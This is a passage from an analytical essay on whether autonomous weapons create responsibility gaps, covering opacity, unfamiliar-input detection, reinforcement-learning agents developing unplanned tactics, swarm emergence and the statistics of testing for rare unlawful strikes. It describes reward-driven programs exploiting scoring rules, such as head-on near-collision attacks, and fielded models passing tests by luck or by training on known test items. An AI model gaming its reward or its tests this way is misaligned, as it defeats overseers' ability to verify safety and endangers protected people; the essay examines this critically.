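*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* objects that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too. Fear, bad memory and lack of time shape them, and officers can't inspect their soldiers' reasoning. If commanders can still answer for those soldiers, it is unclear why a machine's opacity should excuse them.

This reply is right that armies don't need a full explanation of a decision before they can hold someone responsible for it. But it omits the best reason for treating machines differently, which is that an officer can usually guess what will confuse a soldier, because the same things would confuse the officer. He knows that a private will see badly in fog and may fire too soon after an ambush. He can't predict a learned model's mistakes in the same way, and it may fail to recognise an ambulance when the ground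 behind it changes from sand to grass.

In other respects, soldiers are harder to predict. Engineers can test a frozen model on 100,000 images overnight, and every copy will give the same answers, but nobody can test a platoon that way. If conditions stay close to those of the tests, a commander may well know more about how often his drones will err than about how often his men will. But he can extrapolate further from what he has seen of his men than from the drones' test results.

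The same chapter argues that machines' decisions can be easier to trace than people's. A system can log the information it considered and the options it rejected, whereas a soldier may forget or lie. The wreck in Zaporizhzhia is a small example. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software on the drone's computer, with the code still readable. This let them learn what the drone was looking for without help from the people who launched it.

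The chapter distinguishes traceability from accountability, since a person still has to answer for what a log shows. More important for the premise, investigators read the log after somebody has died, so it can't show that the deployer should have foreseen that death. An entry recording that the model classed a clinic as a command post with 94% confidence also doesn't explain why it did so. But the entry does warn anyone who reads it that the model can make this mistake again.

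### Predicting a failure without explaining it

A simple measurement can sometimes predict how badly a model will do in new conditions. Shaya varied the depression angle while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged about 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15° away, 39% at 30°, and 26% at 45°. A radar crew always knows its angle, so it can estimate the loss of accuracy before anybody fires, without understanding the network.

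The estimate is rough, since results at a gap of 15° ranged from 36.7% to 72.5% depending on which angles were involved. Angles are also unusually easy to measure, and nobody has a comparable scale for how much one town differs from another, or a new kind of camouflage from an old one. But where such a scale exists, a deployer who failed to consult it was careless, and the model's opacity does not excuse that failure.

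### Can a weapon tell that conditions are unfamiliar?

The most ambitious response is to build a weapon that detects unfamiliar input and holds fire. If that worked well, distribution shift would mostly cause the weapon to miss opportunities to fire, and the premise that such weapons are unpredictable would be much weaker.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested how well current methods detect unfamiliar images. They trained networks to identify the kind of place shown in an aerial photograph, then tested them on photographs from other collections. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then used six methods to score how unfamiliar each photograph was, and checked whether the scores separated the new collection from the old.

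The six methods distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones only moderately well. A standard measure is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The six methods got between 0.71 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These methods for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones would be close to useless as a safeguard on a weapon. When the threshold was set so that a method correctly classified 95% of one group, it misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. Depending on which group the threshold favoured, the weapon would either fire in most unfamiliar scenes or refuse to fire in most familiar ones.

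These results may slightly overstate the problem. The new photographs were not very unusual, and the network still classified most of them correctly, so letting them through often did no harm. For a weapon, it matters whether the network is about to make a mistake, which is different from whether the image is unusual. Shaya's missing vehicles show how this difference can be dangerous, since the networks confidently classified them as types they had been trained on.

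Shaya suggests a cruder safeguard that needs no such detector. The system would compare the radar's angle with the nearest angle in its library for each type of vehicle, and pass the decision to a human analyst when the gap was large. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because jamming cuts the link to any analyst, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna. When the gap was large, a weapon like that could only break off its attack, and commanders would have to accept many wasted flights. An enemy could also prevent attacks by making its vehicles look unfamiliar, which gives armies a reason to set the threshold too high.

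Almansour and Tonguz got better results by running statistical tests on batches of 16, 32 or 64 images. The tests generally detected the change more often as the batches grew. One method detected it consistently even with 16 images, while another detected few changes until it had more. A drone diving at a truck has no time to collect 64 separate views, so batch testing does little for the weapon itself.

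A surveillance drone could photograph a town before anyone launched a weapon there, and an engineer could compare a few dozen of the photographs with the training data. The comparison wouldn't reveal what the enemy planned to hide under a net or whether a soldier would try to surrender. But a commander who had the photographs and never ordered the comparison would find it hard to claim that nobody could have known the town differed from the training data.

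## Behaviour nobody designed and weapons that keep learning after fielding

A commander can guard against misrecognition by comparing photographs of a town with the weapon's training data. This does nothing about a weapon that recognises everything correctly but acts in a way its makers never thought of. It also does little about a weapon that has kept learning since its makers tested it, which is the kind Matthias and Scherer had in mind.

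### Rewarding the result and leaving the method open

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward scores the results. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Unlike an image classifier, the program isn't given examples labelled with the right answers. The engineers choose the formula, but the program may find ways to score highly that they never considered.

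The best-known military case is AlphaDogfight, a DARPA contest in which eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry. In the simulator, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet,

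damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

A second of good aim at 500 feet therefore did five times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet.

A program that has just begun training almost never gets its opponent into that cone, so Lockheed's team added rewards for intermediate steps. One policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action, earned points for getting behind the opponent, the position fighter pilots learn to seek. Two others earned points for aiming at the opponent whichever way it was facing, and learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The finished program switched among the three and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, partly with head-on shots.

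The winning program, from Heron Systems, was more extreme. It turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Human pilots in training are not normally allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly, partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

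Nobody designed Heron's program to risk collision in head-on attacks, but the damage formula rewards closing in, and the scoring that Pope and colleagues describe contains no penalty for flying into debris. A fighter pilot who read those rules might well have guessed that some program would attack head on, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Similarly, a designer who gives a weapon no rule protecting prisoners can foresee that it may kill them, even without being able to foresee how.

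### Where the surprises came from

A more recent system is closer to a cheap weapon. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in simulation to steer a small aircraft into enemy drones, then flew it in the Netherlands without explosives. They had to anticipate at least one loophole, since a program that earns points for staying close to its target may score higher by loitering nearby than by hitting it. They therefore made the interception bonus shrink over time.

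The network still developed habits that nobody had asked for. In both simulation and flight, it swung the rudder hard from side to side, which made the aircraft's nose wag, and it cut the throttle when it had lost its target for a while. Anyone who had watched the simulations could have predicted these habits in flight without being able to explain them.

Other behaviour appeared only in the air. For some flights the team projected an imaginary target onto the camera image, and after flying through it the aircraft turned sharply to find it again. The simulation had always ended at interception, so the network had never learned what to do next. In two of eight flights against a moving imaginary target, the aircraft steered away from it, probably because its estimate of the target's position was far outside anything in its training.

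An armed interceptor would normally have exploded before it could turn back, so that surprise matters only if the warhead fails. The engineers also knew exactly where their simulation stopped. They could not have predicted the turn, but they could have warned that nobody knew what the aircraft would do after a pass, and a careful deployer would want that warning.

One flight bears more directly on unlawful killing. The operators mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target drone and switched the network on. The camera soon lost the object, but the interceptor kept flying towards the object's estimated position. The team had trained it to cope with gaps in detection so that it would not give up on real targets, and that training seems to have made it equally persistent after a false one. The team intended the persistence but not this consequence, which they could have discovered by testing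 the interceptor on a wrong target.

Pope and colleagues also found that identical networks given identical inputs produced slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. The differences were around one part in a million, but because the program acted 50 times a second, they sometimes built up enough to turn a win into a loss. So copies of a frozen model may not behave identically. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

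Chaos of this kind makes a single act much harder to predict than how often an outcome will occur. In 100 fights against each of three practice opponents, the version Lockheed entered won 64, 62 and 65. Nobody could have been sure who would win the next fight, but the team had a fair idea of how often its program would win against opponents like those.

### Constraining what the program learned

When the same DARPA programme moved from simulators to a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16, engineers added many restrictions. A safety pilot on board could take over (DARPA, 2023). The team trained and tested its programs to avoid collisions, follow combat training rules and maintain clear avenues of fire, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023 one of the programs flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000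 feet, compared with 100 feet in Heron's simulated attacks.

The programs never broke human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. This is good evidence that engineers can find and suppress unwanted tactics when they control the conditions, but weaker evidence that they can do so in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not have to deal with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

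Engineers can also limit a program's behaviour without knowing what it has learned. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026) built a filter that sits between whoever is flying the X-62A and its controls. They write each limit as a number that must stay above zero, such as the aircraft's height minus the lowest permitted height. The filter constantly calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would keep that number positive. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, and near the limit the backup takes over completely.

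In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot gave the commands, sometimes deliberately trying to break the limits, and the filter enforced those limits every time. It should work the same way on a learned program's commands, because it doesn't depend on why a command is given.

This method depends on quantities that an aircraft can measure, such as height, acceleration and position. It could keep a weapon inside a permitted area, a precaution the Pentagon and the Geneva drafts already call for. But no instrument measures whether a person is surrendering. A filter that enforced the ban on attacking such people would need a recognition model, which could fail as other recognition models do.

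### When surprise is the aim

Commanders have selfish reasons to avoid erratic weapons, but also reasons to want surprising ones. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) proposes training a simulated fighter against copies of itself, in the hope that it will produce tactics "never seen before". UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) says that a commander presumably wouldn't want his own weapons to act too predictably if that helped the enemy to counter them.

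These aims conflict less with the requirement of predictability than they seem to. An air force can let a program invent new ways to turn while people specify which aircraft it may attack. The danger is greater when one learned policy controls both flying and targeting, because a reward for novel flying may also encourage novel choices of target.

### Systems that behave well until they meet

A group of machines can also behave in ways nobody planned, even when each machine does exactly what it did in testing. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, designed drones that each respond only to a few influential neighbours, moving towards them and lining up with them. These rules alone produced several distinct patterns of collective movement. When an intruder approached, the whole group turned quickly,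 spread out for a moment and lined up again within seconds, although no drone contains an instruction for the group to do this.

The researchers could still map the patterns, and they found that adjusting the strength of the drones' responses was an efficient way to make the group more stable or more flexible. So an army can test its own swarm as a whole to find out how it behaves, but the task grows quickly. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on a drone workshop, warns that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. If each drone could be in any of ten situations, there would be ten to test for one drone, 100,000 combinations for five drones and 100 billion billion for twenty.

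The same report says that coordination methods that work in simulation may oscillate or deadlock with real vehicles. A deadlocked swarm usually just fails its mission. Armed drones that lose contact with the group or its leader are more worrying, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) identifies this as a core concern. Evidence from combat is scarce, partly because swarming weapons are "not yet a fully mature class of technology" (*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

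Two opposing systems are harder to test together, because neither army has the other's system. UNIDIR compares the danger to flash crashes in financial markets, in which trading programs reacted to one another at great speed. In a simple model of how this might happen with weapons, one side's system answers any attack with *a* times the firepower it detects, and the other side's answers with *b* times. Each full exchange then multiplies the level of fire by *a* × *b*. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.8, the product is 0.96, and after 30 exchanges the fire falls to about 29% of its original level. If *b* is 0.9 instead, the product is 1.08, and after 30 exchanges the fire is about ten times its original level.

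The first army's testers could measure *a* perfectly and still not know which of these would happen. Human supervisors may not help much, because interactions can develop too quickly or out of sight. UNIDIR gives the example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit how they thought the plant could behave.

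This does support the premise, but mainly about when a disaster happens and how large it is. Anyone who has read about flash crashes can foresee that two automatic systems might escalate. An army can also cap how much its system may fire before a person must approve more, and the cap works whatever *b* turns out to be. Heavier fire between two armies is not unlawful in itself. An interaction would create a responsibility gap only if it led a weapon to strike people it could not lawfully attack, in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

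### Does any fielded weapon learn in combat?

In February 2016 a writer on OxPol, Oxford's politics blog, said there was no evidence of learning weapons in combat. Ten years later there still seems to be no public evidence of a weapon that changes its own parameters in combat, though an army that had one would have little reason to announce it.

Ukraine is the most likely place to find a weapon that keeps learning after fielding. Both sides use AI-powered drones, and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). But the learning known to the public happens far from the front. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million labelled battlefield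 frames. Ukraine delays releasing the data to protect soldiers, and British companies must work with it inside a secure system without downloading it. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar plan by the company Enabled Intelligence to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage.

Under this arrangement, people label old footage, engineers train a model on powerful computers, and somebody decides to install it on drones. The model on each drone then stays fixed until the drone crashes or receives an update.

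There are practical reasons to work this way. A drone that explodes on its target can't learn from the result, and training takes far more computing power than a small drone carries. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month on a server with eight graphics processors to train each of their basic policies, while the Dutch interceptor found its targets with a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer and an added AI chip. The programs that flew the X-62A practised in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

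Some weapons may appear to be learning when they are only reacting. The interceptor updates its estimate of the target's position and speed in flight and changes course accordingly, but its network stays the same.

With central retraining, no drone has its own learning history like that of Scherer's weapon in Sana'a, and engineers can correct every drone after one records an error. But a flawed update affects every drone that receives it. A person has to release the update, so that person has a chance to test it first and can answer for not doing so.

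### What governments say about weapons that learn

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) makes the most explicit proposal. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and suggests banning weapons with five characteristics. They are lethal, they operate without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, and they kill regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth is "evolution", meaning that a weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

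The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. It would not cover a weapon that rewrote itself in unexpected ways, as long as somebody could switch it off. The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks already prohibits a weapon that kills regardless of its target, whether or not it evolves. The evolution criterion therefore seems to add little in practice. Lawfare noted that an earlier Chinese paper with the same list characterised autonomous weapons very narrowly.

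In 2022, China acknowledged that governments need more specific criteria for evolution, and it would require acceptable weapons to remain under human control. But its *Working paper* (2025) offers only general principles and does not mention learning.

The Geneva group's draft sets a lower threshold by barring weapons from changing their own mission parameters. That rule would cover a weapon that learned to attack a new class of target, whether or not anyone could stop it. It might not cover one that learned to recognise the same class differently, which is closer to what went wrong in Sana'a.

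### Will learning stay switched off?

Defenders of the existing rules can argue that no army will be able to certify a weapon that changes itself. The Pentagon requires renewed testing after changes, and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight. If regulators did not yet know how to approve a program that no longer changes, they were unlikely to start with one that learns in flight. Armies also have their own reason to be cautious, because an enemy could feed a learning weapon misleading data, as the OxPol writer warned.

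The need to update quickly creates pressure to let weapons keep learning after fielding. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes updating the X-62A's programs from flight data and flying them again within hours. Models in Ukraine need constant new data to keep up with the enemy, and jamming can cut off their updates. Onboard learning would be most useful in weapons that stay out of contact for long periods, such as uncrewed submarines, but people are also least able to supervise these weapons.

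Learning will probably stay off in cheap strike drones for some time, mainly because it is impractical. Preventing it in more expensive weapons with long missions would depend more on regulation, which may not be strong enough. The Geneva draft is not binding, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

Faster central updates could also cause a deployer much the same difficulty as on-board learning. Each update makes earlier tests partly obsolete, so if engineers replace a drone's model every night, the lieutenant who launches it in the morning may know as little about it as Scherer's lieutenant knew about his. That may excuse the lieutenant who launches the drone, but it does not excuse the people who chose to send out new models faster than they could test them.

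The strongest version of the premise therefore depends on weapons that do not seem to be in service. Matthias's argument requires a machine that rewrites its own rules as it runs, and Scherer's requires one whose experience makes it different from every other copy. A defender of the premise can instead point to emergent behaviour, which already exists in frozen models. But in the documented cases, most of the odd behaviour appeared in simulations or flight tests, before anyone armed the system, so the defender has to show that careful tests would have missed the behaviour that killed someone.

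## How much testing can show about rare unlawful strikes

Careful tests can miss a lethal fault because the fault is rare. If a weapon attacks someone it may not lawfully attack in one of every 1,000 engagements, there is about a 90% chance that 100 trials will include no such attack. Testers who saw that result would have learned very little about how often the weapon kills unlawfully.

### Why it takes thousands of clean trials

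Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fails in any one trial, where a failure is an attack on a protected person or object. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that the trials are independent. Testers can then ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to be a surprise, which by convention means a result with a chance of 5% or less. They solve

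(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a particular operation.

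| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | about 240 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If one failure occurs in *n* trials, testers need more trials to support the same upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 4.74/*n*, compared with about 3/*n* when there are no failures. At a failure rate of 4.74/*n*, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none.

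These figures are upper limits on the error rate. A weapon with 2,995 clean trials may err once in 1,500 engagements or never, and the trials cannot show which. The rule would also reject many good weapons. A weapon that errs once in 3,000 engagements has a third of the error rate allowed by a standard of 1 in 1,000, but only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Armies can therefore object to such tests for honest as well as dishonest reasons.

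How low the ceiling on the weapon's error rate has to be depends on how often human crews make the same error. If crews strike a protected object once in 50 engagements, 149 trials without such a strike are enough to show that the weapon does better, but if they do so once in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000. The army seldom knows the crews' actual rate.

The number of trials needed also grows with the size of the campaign. To be 95% confident that the expected number of wrongful strikes is below one, testers need about three trials for every planned engagement, all without a wrongful strike. The commander planning 400 engagements would need about 1,200 trials. Not all of them have to be live firings, since testers can fly the weapon without its warhead and record what it would have attacked.

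### Trials that are not independent

The formula gives the same answer whether or not the trials are independent, so testers have to check independence separately. Suppose they test the weapon that is flawless except in dust storms, which come one day in 200. They fly 300 trials a day for ten days, see no failures in 3,000 trials, and report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But ten days have a 95% chance of containing no storm, so a weapon that errs once in 200 engagements on average will pass this test about 95% of the time. If the trials had been independent, its chance of passing would have been about one in three million.

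Ten days of testing give the testers only ten samples of weather. If no unlawful strikes occur on those days, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the weather would cause such strikes on fewer than about 26% of days. Showing that the rate is below one day in 200 would take 598 days without an unlawful strike.

Testing a frozen model on the same image twice adds almost no evidence. Engineers can run the model on 100,000 images overnight, but if the images are frames from a few videos of a dozen vehicles, the test provides much less evidence than 100,000 unrelated images would.

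*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. It covers AI agents that help staffs plan and direct operations, and excludes simpler systems such as image classifiers. The assumption is even weaker for agents, because each step depends on the one before and an early mistake can spoil every later step. A weapon that plans its own search would have this problem in addition to those caused by weather.

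### Trials that do not resemble use

A trial is evidence about an error only if the weapon had a chance to make that error. Suppose someone tries to surrender in one engagement out of 100. Then 2,995 realistic trials will include about 30 surrenders. If the weapon handles all 30 correctly, testers can say that it errs in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, but they can say only that it shoots fewer than about one in ten of the people who try to surrender. A commander who expects many surrenders, for example from a surrounded battalion that is short of food, needs the second figure.

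Testers can fix this by staging 2,995 surrenders, but only if they have thought to test for surrender. They also have to count the errors that matter legally, because a detector can make those few errors and still score well on accuracy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

An army that wants to use the weapon in many settings needs more trials, because the failure rate can differ between settings. Four kinds of terrain and five kinds of target, for example, make 20 combinations. Spread evenly, 2,995 trials come to about 150 for each combination, and 150 trials without a failure show only that the rate there is below about 1 in 50. The weapon could fail once in 50 engagements against trucks in woodland and never anywhere else, and its average rate across the 20 combinations would still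 be 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination takes 20 × 2,995 = 59,900 trials without a failure.

The weapon is very unlikely to be that bad in all 20 combinations at once, so it would be a mistake to plan as if it were. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. An army can use the overall ceiling if it fights in all 20 combinations in the same proportions as the test, but a commander who will fight only in woodland can't.

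Twenty combinations is very few. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the Pentagon's test teams, puts the number of conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet at billions to trillions. This is plausible because 20 factors with four settings each, such as four kinds of cloud cover, already make about 1.1 trillion combinations.

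Testers cope by sampling. A few dozen well-chosen trials can include every *pair* of settings across all 20 factors, such as snow with a low sun. These trials catch many faults that two factors cause together, but miss some that require three. Testers also group similar cases and try a few from each group, which assumes that the software handles the grouped cases in similar ways. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning agent that proposes moving two military units. One move is harmless, and the other leaves the main attack unprotected an hour before it starts. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" would consider one trial enough to cover them.

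Finally, testers cannot measure a weapon's error rate in conditions that none of their trials include, however many trials they run, and those conditions can account for most of its errors even if they arise in only a small share of engagements.

### When an update changes the model

Strictly, trials of one version of a model are evidence only about that version. Wallach told the diplomats that every corrected error and every new feature can change a system's behaviour in ways that only further extensive testing will reveal, and that no military could afford to keep testing systems that are continually upgraded. An army that replaces its drones' model every night would need 2,995 new trials each night, all without an unlawful strike, to keep claiming with 95% confidence that the rate of such strikes is below 1 in 1,000.

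He is probably too pessimistic about software that engineers can test without flying it. They can run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 images and look only at the cases where the two disagree, a method called differential testing. If there are 40 such cases, one person can examine them quickly. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

If developers test many versions of a model, an unsafe one may pass by luck. Suppose they produce 20 versions that all err once in 1,000 engagements on average, and run each through 2,995 trials. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version has a clean record. The developers can then field that version with test results that make it seem safer than it is. Reusing a single test is no better, because developers who have seen its questions can train the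 model to answer them.

For this reason, the Pentagon's office for operational testing requires, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a test set that the developers never see. The set must include examples unlike the training data, and the manual lists enlarging it over time as an option. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, the method behind the dogfighting programs, because the office judged that test procedures for it were not mature.

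The manual is policy, but a guidebook is optional because Pentagon test guidance is generally not binding, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its testing policies before the end of the year. Programmes may not always follow such documents, as Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) suggests.

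Testing is less informative for adaptive weapons, because they can change without an announced update. The guidebook describes test results for a learning system as a "snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid anything brown. It also warns that a system which keeps learning may forget its training for rare but important situations. Surrender is one such situation. A weapon that passed 2,995 staged surrenders, and then fought for three months without meeting one, might have lost the ability that the testers certified.

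### Simulation

Simulation is the obvious way to run 30,000 trials. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation makes it less realistic. Even in real time, 29,956 ten-minute engagements would take one computer about seven months, or 100 computers two days.

The resulting ceiling applies only to a simulated weapon in a simulated environment. The guidebook advises testers to run many simulated trials and check them against a small number of live ones, and it calls the mismatch between the two the "reality gap". This check works well for ordinary performance but badly for rare failures. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure in 10,000 engagements, and the weapon then completes 300 live trials without failing. A weapon that actually fails once in 300 engagements, more than 30 times as often as predicted,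 would still have a 37% chance of passing all 300 trials.

A simulator also contains only what its programmers put in. The Dutch interceptor turned back after flying through its target because the simulation had always stopped at that point, and simulated soldiers surrender only in the ways that somebody thought to program. So simulation is much better at showing that a weapon's makers could foresee an unlawful strike than at showing that they couldn't. If the weapon shoots simulated prisoners, its makers have been warned, and they can't use the lack of such shootings in the field as an excuse. If it never shoots them, the makers still have less evidence that it will spare real prisoners than the number of trials suggests.

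### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling. The guidebook recommends red teams that try to trick the weapon, automated searches near the limits of what it can handle, and tests that feed it invalid inputs or cut its network connection to see whether it fails safely.

Analysts can look for some failures without running trials. In one method, they start with the losses people want to avoid and map who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, they then ask what would happen if the controller omitted it, gave it when it should not, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up too long. For a weapon ordered to attack a trench, asking the last question quickly brings up the case of soldiers who surrender during the attack. The guidebook reports that a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural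 network, after the mandatory safety reviews and before the flight tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

That is quite strong evidence that someone could have foreseen such problems. It is also evidence that following the required process did not reveal them, which matters for the dilemma that defenders of the existing rules rely on. A programme could have passed its mandatory reviews with 50 discoverable dangers still in it.

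The 3/*n* rule can't be applied to failures that testers provoke. If a red team fools a weapon in 12 of 20 attempts, that doesn't show that the weapon errs 60% of the time, because an enemy may be less clever or less persistent. But the red team has learned what kind of mistake the weapon makes, which testers can't learn from trials without failures. For assigning blame, the kind of mistake often matters more than the rate. A commander who knows only that a weapon passed 2,995 trials without error knows that errors are rare but not what form they would take, so he can't guard against them. If he has seen the weapon mistake a stretcher party for a mortar crew, he can keep it away from aid stations.

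The people in charge have an incentive not to test thoroughly, since every failure they find is written proof that they foresaw it. But ignorance should excuse them only if a reasonable search would have missed the failure. If a week of red-teaming would have exposed it, they ought to have known about it.

### Permitting less

An army can also narrow the claim it has to prove. If it shows a low failure rate in only two of the 20 combinations of terrain and target, and forbids the weapon in the rest, it needs 5,990 clean trials instead of 59,900. The guidebook calls this task-based certification and compares it to how human operators earn qualifications one at a time. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. They think the documented methods can't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave but could, once they mature, support narrower ones, such as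 claims about a bounded mission.

This is the best remedy available, and it makes responsibility much clearer, because somebody has to decide to use the weapon outside its permission. But soldiers do use weapons beyond their original purpose, often for good reasons. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to drop on moving vehicles. Those crews could judge the results and adjust. A crew that did the same with an autonomous weapon would be relying on software that had never been tested on the new task. Anyone who writes a permission should expect somebody to use the weapon in ways it doesn't cover.

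### Watching the weapon in service

Some failures are too rare to show up in any test before fielding, so the Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testing continue afterwards. The 3/*n* rule also applies to real engagements, provided that somebody finds out what the weapon hit. However, the first failure may kill someone. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an army has to fight about 700 engagements for an even chance of seeing a failure.

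It also matters who collects the results. Suppose the weapon makes a wrongful strike in 1 of every 1,000 engagements on average, and 50 units each use it 20 times. Any one unit has a 98% chance of seeing no wrongful strike, and its officers will sincerely regard the weapon as safe. Across all 1,000 engagements, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Only people who collect every unit's reports can learn the true rate. If nobody collects them, whoever should have arranged it is to blame for the resulting ignorance.

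Monitoring a model's inputs can give a warning before anybody dies. The Department of Defense manual requires a plan for detecting changes in the system or its surroundings that may call for more testing, and criteria for when to do that testing. Testers must also support timely detection of changes in the incoming data and the ability to return to an earlier version if a new one goes wrong. Returning to an earlier version is an easy and underrated safeguard because it does not require anyone to understand what went wrong.

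Changes that arise inside a system are harder to notice. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own inferences, which the incoming officer can't distinguish from observations. The software version never changes, so nothing prompts a new test, and the records still describe the system as it was when tested. Similarly, the behaviour of a weapon with a frozen model and a memory could drift as the contents of its memory changed.

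One proposal is that evidence from tests should expire under stated conditions, and that a named owner should take responsibility for any remaining uncertainty. This resembles Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit but is considerably fairer, because the owner would know what the tests covered, when the evidence expired and what nobody had measured.

### Who can tell that the weapon has left its tested conditions

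A deployer can predict fairly well how often a weapon will err under the conditions it was tested in, and an army can work out in advance how much testing this requires. Under other conditions, the test results no longer apply, and a deployer who still relies on them is at fault only if he could have known that.

The Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A weapon could pass every accuracy trial and still do badly on these measures.

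Who must check the limits depends on how the testers write them down. If the lieutenant has a card that reads "daylight, no snow, tracked vehicles, open country", he can check the conditions by looking around, and he is to blame if he launches in a snowstorm. If the limit is a statistical distance between today's images and the training data, only an engineer with the right software can check it, so the duty falls on the engineer and on whoever decided whether one should be on call. After launch, the weapon may cross the limit where neither the lieutenant nor the engineer can see it, which is another reason to keep its flight short.

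A weapon may have limits that nobody recorded because nobody knew they mattered. Its model might depend on the noise pattern of one camera, and the army might replace that camera with a better one. The weapon would then be operating outside its tested conditions, but nobody would have reason to notice, because the trials had been clean and the lieutenant's card still matched the weather and the targets. Until the first reports came in, the premise that the weapon is unpredictable would hold. But a rule requiring new trials after any hardware change would have caught the problem, and the Department of Defense manual lists new sensors among the changes that call for evaluators to measure the system's performance again.

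## Whether the testing rules are followed

A rule that calls for new trials when a weapon gets a new camera helps only if somebody runs the trials. The Pentagon publishes detailed rules for autonomous weapons, but there is much less public evidence about whether its staff follow them. Most of that evidence concerns the offices that supervise testing, because officials rarely discuss particular weapons.

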